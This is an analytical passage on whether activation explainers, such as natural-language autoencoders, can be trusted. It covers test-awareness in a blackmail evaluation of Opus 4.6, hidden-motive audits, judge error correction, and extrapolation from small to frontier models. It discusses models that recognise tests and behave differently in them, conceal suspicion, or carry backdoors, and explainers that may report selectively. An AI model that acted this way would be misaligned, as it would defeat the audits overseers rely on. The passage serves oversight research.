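Scientists once had to calibrate thermometers when nobody could look up the right temperature. Freiman and Miller describe Hasok Chang's history of how they did it. Thermometers that worked on different principles agreed at 0 and 100 degrees but disagreed in a lukewarm bath. Scientists adjusted them using theories about what caused the differences, chose the ones they thought best, and used those to develop the next generation.

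Researchers could treat suspicion similarly. Ordinary coding transcripts could provide the low fixed point, and prompts that openly announce a test could provide the high one, though even an announcement doesn't guarantee suspicion. So far, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that their measure moves in the right direction. They write that if it finds suspicion in 20% of transcripts, this doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. The NLA is like a thermometer without a scale, and explainers that share its training method can't provide the independent check that thermometers built on different principles provided for each other.

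*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) applies two conditions for trustworthy human testimony, competence and audience-orientation, to AI systems without crediting them with beliefs. Audience-orientation means responsiveness to the needs of the people who depend on a source. But the NLA's text was shaped for the reconstructor, not for human readers. People can still learn a lot from it, as they do from conversations they overhear, but nothing in the reward discourages a phrase that helps the reconstructor and misleads human readers.

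Petruzella (2026), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, warns against switching between treating an AI as a witness and treating it as an instrument. People treat chatbots as witnesses when they argue with them and accept their corrections, yet dismiss whatever chatbots say about their own inner states. He thinks there is no principled reason for this. An auditor could make a similar mistake by accepting an explainer's reassuring reports as testimony and dismissing its alarming ones as malfunctions. She can avoid this by treating all the reports as data to verify, which Petruzella allows as a consistent position.

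### Reporting what the target model would conceal

A researcher could also treat Opus 4.6 as the witness and ask it whether the transcript came from a test. But the question may make the model suspect a test, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that it might answer dishonestly. The reward for reconstruction encourages the verbalizer to describe everything in the activation, so it may report what the target model would conceal.

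We have good reason not to rely on a model's account of itself. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traces where such statements come from in Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of open models. Denials of consciousness were almost absent from the huge body of text used in early training but common in the small set of example dialogues used later. Šekrst concludes that neither denials nor claims of consciousness are evidence of whether a model is conscious. The models studied were small, with at most 1.4 billion parameters.

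Šekrst argues that a machine's statement counts as evidence about its inner state only if the statement is about that machine and is connected to the state it reports. An explainer describes another model, so the first condition becomes that its reports must be about that model. It isn't obvious that the verbalizer's statement "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me" meets this condition. The word "me" could refer to Opus 4.6, or the verbalizer could be imitating how a suspicious character would talk.

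The best evidence that an NLA can report what its target conceals is the audit of Claude Haiku 3.5, where an NLA that started as a copy of the model still revealed the model's hidden motive. But the reward gives only a weak incentive to mention everything. If suspicion accounts for 0.1% of the variance in an activation, leaving it out would lower the FVE by at most 0.001, for example from 0.701 to 0.700.

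A disposition to conceal may also be harder to remove than a false sentence. The sentence about Carthage disappeared because it took up space, which an omission does not do. If the verbalizer inherited a tendency to leave something out, training would remove that tendency only if mentioning the omitted thing improved the reconstruction more than other words in the same space.

### Leading questions

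Leading questions can suggest the answer, so courts restrict them, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to unprompted reports. In oracles they had trained themselves, simple rewordings, such as asking "Why did the assistant answer with this?" or whether the assistant had answered out of ethical concern, shifted scores by as much as 10% in either direction.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the model suspects a test in 10% of transcripts. When asked whether the model is suspicious, an oracle answers yes for 95% of the transcripts where it is and 60% of those where it isn't. An NLA mentions suspicion unprompted for 30% of the first group and 2% of the second. A yes from the oracle raises the probability of suspicion from 10% to about 15%, while a mention by the NLA raises it to about 63%.

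The advantage reverses when the explainer doesn't report suspicion. A "no" from this oracle lowers the probability to about 1%, but an NLA explanation that doesn't mention suspicion lowers it only to 7%. An auditor who wants to rule something out may therefore do better to ask about it directly.

Leading questions can also influence an NLA. It first learns from guesses made by Claude, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt for those guesses "leads the witness". Because this happens during training, it affects every later report. Researchers introduce another question when they use a grader to search the NLA's text for signs of suspicion. The verbalizer never receives that question, but the grader may read suspicion into an ambiguous phrase.

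### Answering from its own knowledge

A witness should report what she saw, not what she assumes happened. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models that describe activations meet this standard. It used two methods older than NLAs: Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a model that has had no special training, and LIT, which trains a model to answer questions about activations.

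On questions such as which currency a country uses, Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% correctly from the text alone. LIT, with access to the activations, also reached 64%, and Patchscopes reached 38%. Li and colleagues then trained target models on facts about invented people. When the answers were also invented, such as made-up countries and foods, neither method named any correctly. In another version, they shuffled real countries, foods and hobbies among the people so that a name no longer hinted at the answer. The describing model's answers then matched the stereotypes suggested by the names better than the facts the target had learned.

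They also did the reverse, teaching the facts to the describing model but not to the target. LIT still gave the taught answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, because each question had at most ten possible answers. The experiments used models of about eight billion parameters and mostly tested question answering, so they don't show that NLAs have the same fault.

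An NLA starts as a copy of its target, which reduces the gap in knowledge between the two but makes the fault harder to notice. Suppose the verbalizer recovers the outline of the blackmail story and describes it as staged. Because the verbalizer is a modified copy of Opus 4.6, that description may be a good prediction of what Opus 4.6 would say if asked. But, like the answer to a follow-up question, it wouldn't show that Opus 4.6 already suspected the story was staged when it decided not to blackmail Kyle.

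Li and colleagues suggest testing cases in which the two models respond differently to the same input. To test reports of suspicion, researchers could train a new version of the target to treat some harmless detail, such as a lighthouse, as a sign that it is being tested. They could then apply the old NLA, which never learned this association. (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues didn't study this carefully, but they report that NLAs seem to work well on further-trained versions of their targets.) If the old NLA reported suspicion in stories with a lighthouse only when the activations came from the new version, the NLA's own knowledge could not easily explain the result.

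### An explainer with a reason to mislead

Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, discusses experts whose sincerity is uncertain or whose interests may differ from the hearer's. Instruments may raise the same problem. Bernard Williams argued that when a machine prints something that doesn't match its inner state, it has broken down rather than lied, but Freiman and Miller report Philip Nickel's reply that designers can build insincerity in. For example, a call centre's recording may say that you are third in line because its designers think this will keep you from hanging up. Car makers also set speedometers to show more than the true speed.

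A consistent error, such as a speedometer that always reads high, is easy to correct for, but selective errors are much more dangerous. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and fully reduced pollution only during them, so their good results were poor evidence of how they performed on the road. An explainer could fail in this way without having any feelings or plans, if its training, its designers or its origin as a copy of the target made false reports more likely on some subjects than on others.

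Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that her explainer hides suspicion half the time and a 90% chance that it never does. Either way, it makes no other errors. If it then names 1,000 secret words correctly, her estimate should stay at 10%, because the explainer would have done this in either case. Ten correct reports in a row on models with planted suspicion would lower her estimate to about 0.01%, because an explainer that hides suspicion half the time would get all ten right only about once in 1,000 attempts (0.5¹⁰).

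That assumes the explainer treats planted cases like real ones, but language models can recognise tests and behave differently in them. The verbalizer's prompt also reveals its purpose by describing "an important investigation into activation vectors". If an explainer were honest only on planted cases, even a perfect record on them would leave the auditor's estimate at 10%.

The likely direction of the dishonesty also matters. Courts give some weight to statements against a speaker's interest because people rarely invent things that harm them. The blackmail report makes a reassuring test result look worse, so an explainer biased towards protecting Opus 4.6 would probably have left it out. This kind of bias doesn't make the report less credible, but a lack of reported suspicion in other transcripts becomes less reassuring. An auditor who worries about concealment also has to investigate some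 transcripts in which the explainer reported nothing, because checking only what it reports won't reveal omissions.

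## Who verifies the verifier

An auditor who looks for what an explainer left out needs another method for finding out what the target model represented, and that method can also be wrong. If she tests it with a third method, the third can be wrong too.

Most of the scores in earlier sections depend on a chain of judgments. When Haklay and colleagues scored their agent, GPT-5 judged whether its descriptions of attention heads matched published ones. The published descriptions came from human experts, who had interpreted their own experiments and were sometimes wrong, as with the "previous token" head that usually attended to other tokens. The agent's score therefore depends on the judge, the published labels and the experts' reading of their results. A mistake in any of these changes the score, but the score doesn't show where the mistake is.

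The choice of judge also matters. In Chen's data from Neuronpedia, the average fuzzing score on the same 500 features was 0.864 with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge and 0.812 with Llama 3.1 70B. Even the arithmetic needs checking. Chen recomputed 1,001 scores from the judges' stored verdicts, and 112 of them differed from the scores that Neuronpedia displays. (The average barely changed, from 0.845 to 0.838.)

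Both grounds for trust face this regress. A track record is a count of the cases in which the explainer was right, so somebody must already have established the right answers. Case-by-case evidence concerns the explanation itself, but somebody still has to trust the check. For example, a researcher who tests the blackmail report by making the scenario more realistic assumes that her changes would make the model less suspicious, and that she can tell when the NLA's text expresses suspicion.

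### An endless chain, a circle or a stopping point

Ancient sceptics argued that any attempt to justify a claim either goes on forever, returns to something it has already used, or stops at something nobody has justified. Interpretability research has examples of all three.

For one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude make evaluation prompts more realistic. They spot-checked that the new prompts still set the same task, and a separate Claude grader compared the two versions for realism. The grader often, but not always, preferred the rewritten version. Another grader could check that one, and so on indefinitely. In practice people run out of time or money, so the last step goes unchecked.

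Haklay and colleagues came close to a circle with their weight-swapping test, which doesn't need the experts' labels. To show that the test measured something useful, they compared its results with how well each run agreed with the experts' groups. The rank correlation was between 0.32 and 0.74 on four circuits, but only 0.03 on the fifth, the IOI circuit in Pythia-160M. That circuit contains the doubtful "previous token" head, so either the test or the experts' labels could be at fault. (The circle isn't complete, because the test also relies on measured changes in the model's predictions.)

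In the audit of Claude Haiku 3.5, the chain of verification ends because everyone who scores the audit treats the presence of the planted motive as known.

### An explainer that grades itself

Suppose a laboratory runs an NLA on 1,000 activations. It checks each explanation by having the same NLA describe the activation again and comparing the two texts. They match every time, so the laboratory reports that 1,000 out of 1,000 explanations were right.

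Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, examines a similar argument about the senses. You believe there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and I check by looking. After many such checks, I find that 97% of beliefs based on perception were true and conclude that perception is reliable. But I had to rely on perception to establish the premises, which Alston calls *epistemic circularity*. This differs from the crudest kind of circular reasoning, in which the conclusion is one of the premises. A camera wouldn't remove the circularity, since somebody has to look at the photographs or at whatever instrument reads them.

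Alston claims that such an argument can still justify its conclusion. He assumes that a person may be justified in holding beliefs based on her senses without first being justified in believing that her senses are reliable. If so, the premises about goldfinches are already justified, and she can infer the conclusion from them by ordinary induction. He defends the assumption by arguing that rejecting it leads to a regress. If experience can justify a belief only together with a justified belief that experience is reliable, then that combination should itself need a further belief that such combinations are reliable, and so on without end. At some point, meeting a condition has to be enough, and Alston asks why having the experience shouldn't be enough in the first place.

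Alston also accepts that the argument cannot rationally persuade anyone who really doubts the senses, because that person won't accept the premises. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* identifies further limits on the usefulness of such arguments and concludes that Alston's view has more serious drawbacks than he thought.

The laboratory with the self-grading NLA is in a worse position than someone who relies on her senses. Alston calls a source *basic* if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use premises from that source. Perception is plausibly basic, so people who defend its reliability have to argue in a circle. The laboratory could have avoided circularity, because an NLA isn't basic: researchers can edit prompts, change activations or search training data without using the NLA.

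### Roxanne's gauge and the red table

In 2000, the philosopher Jonathan Vogel based an objection to reliabilism on this kind of circularity. As Titelbaum recounts in *Tell Me You Love Me*, a driver called Roxanne learns how much petrol she has by reading her car's gauge. The gauge is reliable, but she has no justification for believing that it is, or that it isn't. One day it reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full. She also sees that the gauge reads "full", so she infers that it is right this time. After repeating this for many days, she concludes that the gauge has a perfect record and must be reliable.

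Roxanne has never looked in the tank, and hardly anyone thinks she has learned that her gauge works. Yet every step seems acceptable to a simple reliabilist, because her belief about the tank comes from a reliable gauge, her belief about the reading comes from reliable eyesight, and the rest is ordinary reasoning. Philosophers call her procedure *bootstrapping*.

Stewart Cohen's problem of *easy knowledge*, from 2002, can arise from a single observation. A father tells his son that a table in a shop is red, because it looks red. The son asks whether it could be a white table under red light. The father answers that the table is red, so it can't be white. His reasoning is valid, but he hasn't checked the lighting. An auditor would make the same mistake if she inferred from the NLA's report that Opus 4.6 suspected a test, and then concluded that the NLA hadn't mislabeled a staged story as suspicion.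 The NLA would have produced the same report if it had made that error.

*Bootstrap and rollback* (Kallestrup 2012) attributes both problems to *basic knowledge*, which is knowledge that a person gets from a reliable process without first knowing that the process is reliable. Reliabilists accept that such knowledge exists. Cohen and Vogel argue that anyone who has it can bootstrap from it to knowing that the process is reliable.

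Philosophers disagree about where Roxanne goes wrong. Titelbaum objects to *no-lose investigations*, which can support a claim but could never have counted against it. Barnett thinks the mistake comes earlier, because nobody should rely on a questionable source about anything, including its own reliability.

The two diagnoses imply different advice for the laboratory. If it runs the NLA at a high temperature, two explanations of the same activation can disagree. The laboratory could then get a bad result, so the investigation is no longer no-lose. But an NLA that consistently infers suspicion from staged stories will still pass. On Barnett's diagnosis, the laboratory shouldn't have counted either explanation until it had some other reason to trust the NLA.

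### A reliabilist reply and its cost

Reliabilists can reject bootstrapping without giving up basic knowledge. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) argues that banning all such reasoning would go too far, and that relatively modest restrictions are enough to block the objection. For example, one could require that a test of an explainer would probably have come out differently if the explainer were unreliable.

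Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, offers a way to derive such a restriction from reliability itself. He applies reliabilism to degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. One measure of how accurate a degree of confidence is, which he uses as an illustration, is

accuracy = 1 − (truth − confidence)²

where truth is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A way of changing one's mind is reliable to the extent that it leads to accurate confidence, on average, across relevantly similar situations.

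Suppose the explainer is good in half of those situations and bad in the other half, but gives itself a perfect record in all of them. A researcher who raises her confidence that the explainer is good from 0.5 to 0.99 after seeing the record has an accuracy of almost 1 when it is good and about 0.02 when it is bad, which averages 0.51. If she ignores the record and stays at 0.5, her average is 0.75. Bootstrapping is therefore an unreliable way to update, and a reliabilist can reject it for that reason.

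The reply depends on which situations count as similar. If the explainer is good in all of them, a researcher whose confidence jumps to 0.99 does very well. So does one who was at 0.99 before any test, and on Beddor's approach her initial confidence could be justified because it reliably matches the facts. Two laboratories with the same evidence could then differ in whether their trust is justified, and neither could tell whose trust was justified. Some reliabilists avoid this by also requiring that a person has tested a method using her other methods. That would rule out the self-grading NLA, but it brings back the question of who has tested the other methods.

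### Detectors and thermometers without a standard

Scientists have faced the same regress with new instruments. In *Changing Order* (1985), the sociologist Harry Collins described the dispute over the physicist Joseph Weber's claim, made around 1970, to have detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. Physicists couldn't tell which detectors worked without knowing whether waves as strong as Weber claimed were reaching the Earth, and they needed a working detector to find that out. Collins called this the *experimenter's regress*.

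Weber's critics tried to settle the matter by sending artificial electrical pulses into the bars. Their method of analysis detected these pulses better than Weber's did. Weber objected that real waves might have a different shape. Tests with planted suspicion are open to the same objection, because natural suspicion might look different.

Collins concluded that the evidence alone couldn't have ended the dispute. The philosopher Allan Franklin replied that physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's results. For example, Weber had reported simultaneous signals in two distant detectors, but the recordings he compared were about four hours apart because of a mix-up over time zones. Physicists could recognize this error without knowing whether gravitational waves existed. Giving an explainer activations from the wrong prompt is a similar test. If it still reports suspicion just as often, its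 reports don't depend on the activations, and we can tell this without knowing whether the reports are correct.

Hasok Chang's history of thermometers, *Inventing Temperature* (2004), is more encouraging. Early scientists wanted to know whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter. Checking this required comparing its volume with the true temperature, which they could measure only with a thermometer. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a test that didn't require the true temperature. If a type of thermometer is any good, different thermometers of that type should agree. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed well, so he preferred air.

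Chang calls the wider process *epistemic iteration*. People began by relying on their own sensations of hot and cold, though they had no better standard to justify them. They built instruments that roughly agreed with those sensations, and later trusted the instruments enough to correct the sensations. This avoids a vicious circle because in each round people can reject part of what they took for granted in the previous one.

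Researchers can apply Regnault's test to NLAs too. The two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, one started from normal summaries and the other from false ones, rebuilt activations about equally well but described them very differently, so they disagreed like mercury thermometers made with two kinds of glass. A researcher could have found this disagreement without knowing any correct answers, and it is a reason not to treat such NLAs as measuring instruments for specific claims. Agreement between two NLAs would be weaker evidence in their favour, since they might share mistakes.

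Scientists also had many chances to notice that a thermometer was wrong, because temperature is connected to many things people can observe, such as melting, boiling and the pressure of gases. An explainer's report of a model's unspoken suspicion is harder to check, because researchers know of far fewer observable effects of such suspicion.

### Correcting for a judge's errors

A judge doesn't have to be perfect if researchers know how often it is wrong. Its *sensitivity* is the share of correct explanations that it accepts, and its *specificity* is the share of wrong explanations that it rejects. The share it accepts overall is then

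observed accuracy = true accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − true accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true accuracy gives

true accuracy = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% accepts 80% of an explainer's output. The explainer's true accuracy is (0.8 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.6 / 0.7, or about 86%. In a batch of 1,000 explanations, about 857 are correct. The judge accepts 771 of these and 29 of the 143 wrong ones, for a total of 800.

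Moderate uncertainty about the judge has little effect on the corrected accuracy here. If the laboratory estimated the specificity from only 50 wrong explanations, 40 of which the judge rejected, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%, but the corrected accuracy would still be between about 82% and 87%. With a poor judge, whose sensitivity and specificity are each 55%, the denominator is 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the observed accuracy becomes an error of ten points in the corrected accuracy.

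In a numerical version of Regnault's idea, researchers can estimate judges' accuracy from how often they agree, without known answers, if the judges' mistakes are independent. Suppose two equally accurate judges, each as likely to be wrong about a correct explanation as about an incorrect one, agree 82% of the time. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their accuracy a satisfies a² + (1 − a)² = 0.82. If they are better than chance, each is right 90% of the time. With three judges, researchers can drop the assumption that the judges are equally accurate.

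All of these methods fail if the explainer and the judge make the same mistakes. Suppose 700 of 1,000 explanations are correct. In 200 of the 300 wrong ones, the explainer reports suspicion because the story looks staged, and the judge accepts all 200 because it makes the same inference. The judge rejects 80% of the other 100. Its specificity was also 80% in an earlier validation test, but that test happened to include only mistakes like those 100.

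| | Number | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct explanations | 700 | 630 |
| Wrong, with an error the judge shares | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong, with another kind of error | 100 | 20 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **850** |

The observed accuracy is 85% and the true figure is 70%, but the correction raises the estimate to 0.65 / 0.7, or about 93%. The formula is sound, but the judge's specificity on this explainer's mistakes is only 27% (80 of 300). To discover that, the laboratory would need a check that doesn't rely on the same inference from staged stories. Human labels might not help, since people could find the story just as suspicious.

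Shared mistakes are a realistic worry for the NLA that produced the blackmail report, because Claude models wrote its first training summaries, supplied both of its halves and judged its claims about the text.

### How current studies end the chain

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a grader to decide whether an NLA explanation expresses suspicion of a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. Those five or six disagreements are consistent with a true agreement rate of about 93% to 99%.

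How impressive this agreement is depends on how many of the 186 explanations expressed suspicion. If only ten did, a grader that never detected suspicion would have agreed with the researchers about 95% of the time. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately would be more informative.

The transcripts from ordinary coding work give some evidence of how often the grader raises false alarms. If it wrongly found suspicion in 3% of ordinary explanations, independently of each other, it would have flagged about 78% of these transcripts (1 − 0.97⁵⁰), since each has 50 explanations and one is enough to flag it. It flagged only 4%, so false alarms must be much rarer than 3% on coding transcripts, though they could still be common on texts that look more like tests.

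Agreement with people also supports only one step of the chain, because the researchers were judging what the NLA's text meant and couldn't observe what Opus 4.6 believed. Even the meaning was a judgment call, since they found it difficult to separate explanations that refer to a benchmark from those that only describe a type of task. In their published examples, "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" counts as suspicion of being tested (GPQA is a benchmark of hard science questions), while a mention of an Indian chemistry exam format doesn't. Someone could reasonably object that a model can recognise the style of a benchmark without believing it is being tested. If that objection is right, the grader and the researchers agree on a wrong answer.

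In the audit of Claude Haiku 3.5, the researchers froze the grader's rubric once it matched their verdicts on 22 hand-graded reports, so they couldn't later adjust it to get a result they liked. But they had tuned the rubric on those same reports, so the match doesn't show how well the grader does on others. Even a perfect match on 22 new reports would leave room for an error rate of up to 13%. The researchers also added a clause that gives credit for evidence from the model's internals, because an earlier version of the grader had undervalued it. The clause seems fair, but it helps agents that use the NLA, the tool under test. A second set of hand-graded reports, with and without NLA evidence, would show whether the new rubric is too generous.

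For the claims about ordinary text, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the Haiku judge as generally reliable but sometimes wrong, and they give no error rate. The judge accepted 64% of claims about themes and 28% of claims that name a person or other entity. If it accepted 90% of true claims and rejected 90% of false ones in each group, the corrected figures would be about 68% and 23%, so random errors would have made the gap look smaller than it is.

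A judge that is lenient towards vague claims could have created most of the gap. If Haiku accepted half of the false claims about themes because they are hard to refute, only 35% of all theme claims would be true. Hand-grading a few hundred claims of each kind would show how much of the gap is due to the judge's leniency.

Lek and colleagues use DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model from a different company, for all their judgements, and they list this reliance on automated judges as a limitation. They reduce the risk by requiring the judge to quote the source whenever it calls a claim supported or contradicted. Simple software can check whether the quotation appears in the source, but not whether it supports the verdict. A verdict of "unsupported" needs no quotation, so a judge that misses a relevant sentence can count a true claim as confabulated.

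The change of judge also makes studies harder to compare. It may partly explain why Lek and colleagues found that confabulation rose during training while Fraser-Taliante and colleagues did not. Running both judges on the same explanations would show how much of the disagreement comes from the judges.

### What each stopping point leaves unverified

Researchers can't check everything, so they have to choose where to stop. The table compares three places.

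| Stopping point | What people take for granted | What remains unverified |
|---|---|---|
| Planted answers | Training gave the model the intended state | Whether states that arise naturally resemble planted ones |
| Measured effects of interventions | The intervention changed the intended thing, and the software counted the results correctly | Whether the explanation or a rival accounts for the effect |
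| Human judgement | People understood the explanation and the text | Anything people can't observe, and mistakes that most people make |

Planted answers are attractive because researchers know what they tried to plant, but they can end up planting something else. Donnelly and colleagues' sign for recognising a test turned out to track mainly the cues of exam questions. They noticed only because they compared it with other evidence, so even the planted answer needed some checking.

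Measured effects require the least trust in anyone's interpretation. If a model gives odd numbers more often after an intervention, the count doesn't depend on what a judge thinks the explanation means. Interpretation begins when someone says the model changed its answer because it believed even numbers would be penalised.

Human judgement is a good final check for claims about the text, such as whether a passage mentions the Joseon dynasty, but not for the blackmail report. People can confirm that "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me" expresses suspicion, but they would agree on that even if the NLA had invented the sentence.

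Where the auditor stops checking should therefore depend on which mistake she fears most. If she fears that the NLA inferred suspicion from a staged story, more human graders won't help, because they read the same story. It could help to change the model's suspicion without changing the story, or to train a model to regard an obviously staged story as real. If the NLA still reported suspicion in the second case, she would have found the mistake without having to decide whether Opus 4.6 suspected a test.

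## Whether a record on small models holds for frontier models

To teach a model to treat an obviously staged story as real, researchers must be able to retrain it, so they usually work with a fairly small open model. Most known-answer cases come from such models. But the explanations that matter most are about *frontier models*, the most capable systems of their time. Someone who cites the record in a decision about Opus 4.6 is inferring that explainers are reliable on the largest models because they were reliable on models with up to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training).

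The main tests used models of these sizes:

| Test | Target models |
|---|---|
| Scores for labels of features | GPT-2 small (about 124 million parameters), Pythia models up to 6.9 billion |
| Published circuits | GPT-2 small and medium, Pythia-160M, LLaMA-7B |
| Secret words | Four models from 8 to 27 billion |
| A planted sign for recognising tests | Qwen3.5-27B |
| Predicting the effects of prompt edits | Gemma-3-27B |
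| Fourteen hidden behaviours | Llama 3.3 70B |
| One hidden motive | Claude Haiku 3.5 (size not published) |

Llama 3.3 70B is more than 500 times the size of GPT-2 small, so the record already covers a wide range of model sizes. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models, so outsiders can't tell how far beyond that range Opus 4.6 is. Some of these tests also can't be run on Opus 4.6. The agent that Haklay and colleagues built needed a list of the components that matter for its task, and nobody has published such a list for Opus 4.6's behaviour in the blackmail test.

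A new target model also needs a new explainer. An NLA for Qwen2.5-7B can't read activations from Opus 4.6, so a laboratory has to train another one. Only the training recipe's record carries over from small models, and relying on it means assuming that the recipe still produces trustworthy explainers at a scale where nobody has tested it.

### The extrapolator's circle

The philosopher Daniel Steel discusses this kind of inference in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about extrapolation in biology and social science. Suppose a toxicologist tests a substance on rats to find out whether it causes cancer in humans. Her result supports a conclusion about humans only if rats and humans are alike in the relevant ways. To show that they are, she seems to need to know how the substance works in humans, but if she knew that, she wouldn't need the rats. Steel calls this problem the *extrapolator's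 circle*.

Explainers face the same risk of circularity. A track record on Llama 3.3 70B supports a report about Opus 4.6 if explainers can detect suspicion in both models in the same way. To show this, researchers would need to know when Opus 4.6 is suspicious and how it represents suspicion, which is what they wanted to learn from the explainer.

Steel replies that the toxicologist can first work out, step by step, how the substance causes cancer in one animal, and then compare the species only at the steps where they are likely to differ. She can often skip the early steps, because an early difference that mattered would also show up later. One of Steel's examples is aflatoxin B1, a poison from mould that causes liver cancer in rats but has little effect on mice. The liver turns it into a compound that damages DNA, and mice neutralise this compound much better than rats do. Humans are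 closer to rats at that step, so rats are the better guide. Researchers could establish this without a full account of how the poison works in humans.

An explainer's report is also produced in steps. The model forms a suspicion, an activation at some layer and token encodes it, the verbalizer puts it into words, and a reader interprets the words. The best layer to read could easily differ between small and large models, and researchers can compare models on this. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* reports that on secret words the best of three depths was a quarter of the way through Gemma-2-9B but three quarters of the way through both 27-billion-parameter models. The oracle for Qwen3-8B read the middle layer. Copying that setting to Qwen3.6-27B would have produced an oracle that was right 6% of the time, compared with 41% at three quarters of the depth.

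This comparison helped a lot, but it needed known answers for the larger model. The researchers could tell that the middle layer was a bad choice only because they had planted secret words in Qwen3.6-27B too.

The verbalizer is harder to compare because Steel's method starts from a known mechanism, and nobody knows in any detail how a verbalizer gets from an activation to a sentence, even for a model with 7 billion parameters. In the aflatoxin case, researchers can look at a later step instead, since an animal that neutralises the poison ends up with less damage to its DNA. For a verbalizer, the later step is the text, which may be identical whether the verbalizer decoded a suspicion from the activation or inferred one from a staged story. For explainers, comparison at selected points is therefore better at showing that a record doesn't carry over than at showing that it does.

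### A bound on the error for the larger model

Machine learning has a mathematical version of the problem, called *domain adaptation*. A system learns from one kind of data and then has to work on another. Shai Ben-David, John Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, proved a limit on how badly this can go for any rule h that answers yes or no. With S for the small model's cases and L for the large model's, it is

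ε_L(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, L) + λ

Here h could be a rule that reads an NLA explanation and decides whether the model suspected a test. Activations wouldn't work as the input, since models of different sizes have activations of different lengths. The rule's error rate is ε_L(h) on the large model and ε_S(h) on the small model. Researchers can measure ε_S(h) with planted cases.

The term d(S, L) measures how different the two sets of explanations are. Any two rules from the set under consideration disagree on some fraction of the small model's explanations and some fraction of the large model's. The term is twice the largest difference between these two fractions across all pairs of rules. Researchers can estimate it from the explanations alone, without knowing which are true.

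The last term is the smallest total error that any single rule in the set could achieve on both models:

λ = min over h′ of [ε_S(h′) + ε_L(h′)]

Researchers can't measure λ without correct answers for the large model. λ is small if one way of reading explanations works for both models, and large if the same words mean different things in each.

Suppose that explanations of both models mention suspicion 20% of the time and are otherwise alike, so d(S, L) is zero. Every mention is true on the small model, but only half are true on the large one, because the verbalizer often infers suspicion from the story. The large model is never suspicious without a mention. The rule "believe every mention" makes no errors on the small model and is wrong 10% of the time on the large one. No rule has a lower combined error, so λ is 0.1 and the bound is exactly 10%. λ accounts for the entire error, and nobody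 can measure it from unlabelled explanations, even millions of them.

A large λ wouldn't prove that the record fails to carry over, since the formula gives only an upper limit. But anyone who uses the formula to defend a report about Opus 4.6 has to assume that λ is small, which is the same assumption the extrapolator's circle called into question.

### Arguments about transfer

There are decent reasons to expect a record on small models to carry over to frontier models. GPT-2, Pythia and Llama are all transformers, and the NLA recipe has produced readable explanations for models from Qwen2.5-7B to Opus 4.6. But Qwen3.6-27B combines different kinds of attention, and *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* had to change the training software to build an oracle for it.

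Explainers also improve along with their targets. An NLA, for example, starts as a copy of the model it explains. However, a better verbalizer is also better at guessing, and its false reports may be harder to spot. Some of the early record also comes from explainers far more capable than their targets, as when GPT-4 labelled the neurons of GPT-2, and no explainer can have that advantage over the most capable model.

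Opponents of the inference can argue that a larger model may represent things that smaller ones don't, or represent them in a form that a verbalizer can't express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model with a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that some trigger sets off, could be unable to put the trigger into words even though other methods can detect it in the activations. They say it is unclear how much this limits NLAs, and that it hasn't been an obstacle in their audits so far. But an audit is a poor way to discover this limitation, because nothing in the text shows the auditor that information is missing.

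Planted behaviours may also differ from natural ones. When researchers train a model to keep a secret, they give it many examples in a short time, all with the same purpose. A suspicion of being tested may develop from scattered examples throughout training, and the model may represent it less distinctly. Donnelly and colleagues planted a sign that came to track the cues of exam questions, although they had intended something broader.

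The objection that models recognise tests becomes more serious as models become more capable. A known-answer case is itself a test, and a model that recognises this may represent different things from one that takes the case for real work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists two related possibilities among the limitations of its case about misalignment: that capabilities and propensities change suddenly with scale, and that models recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

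The arguments that a record on small models holds for frontier models are strongest for claims about a text's topic. A larger model has to represent the topic of its input, and readers can check a sample of these claims on the larger model itself. The objections mostly concern claims about hidden states, for which nobody has a comparable sample.

### Results from different sizes

If explainers improved steadily from small models to large ones, a researcher could extend the trend. Lek and colleagues tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, with the same judge for all of them. The last column shows how well the judge could predict, from the explanation alone, whether the model would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification. (It is a macro-F1 score, which gives each of the three outcomes equal weight.)

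| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text | Questions about the text answered correctly | Behaviour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% | 82.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 84.7% | 83.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 85.7% | 84.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 82.7% | 65.1 |

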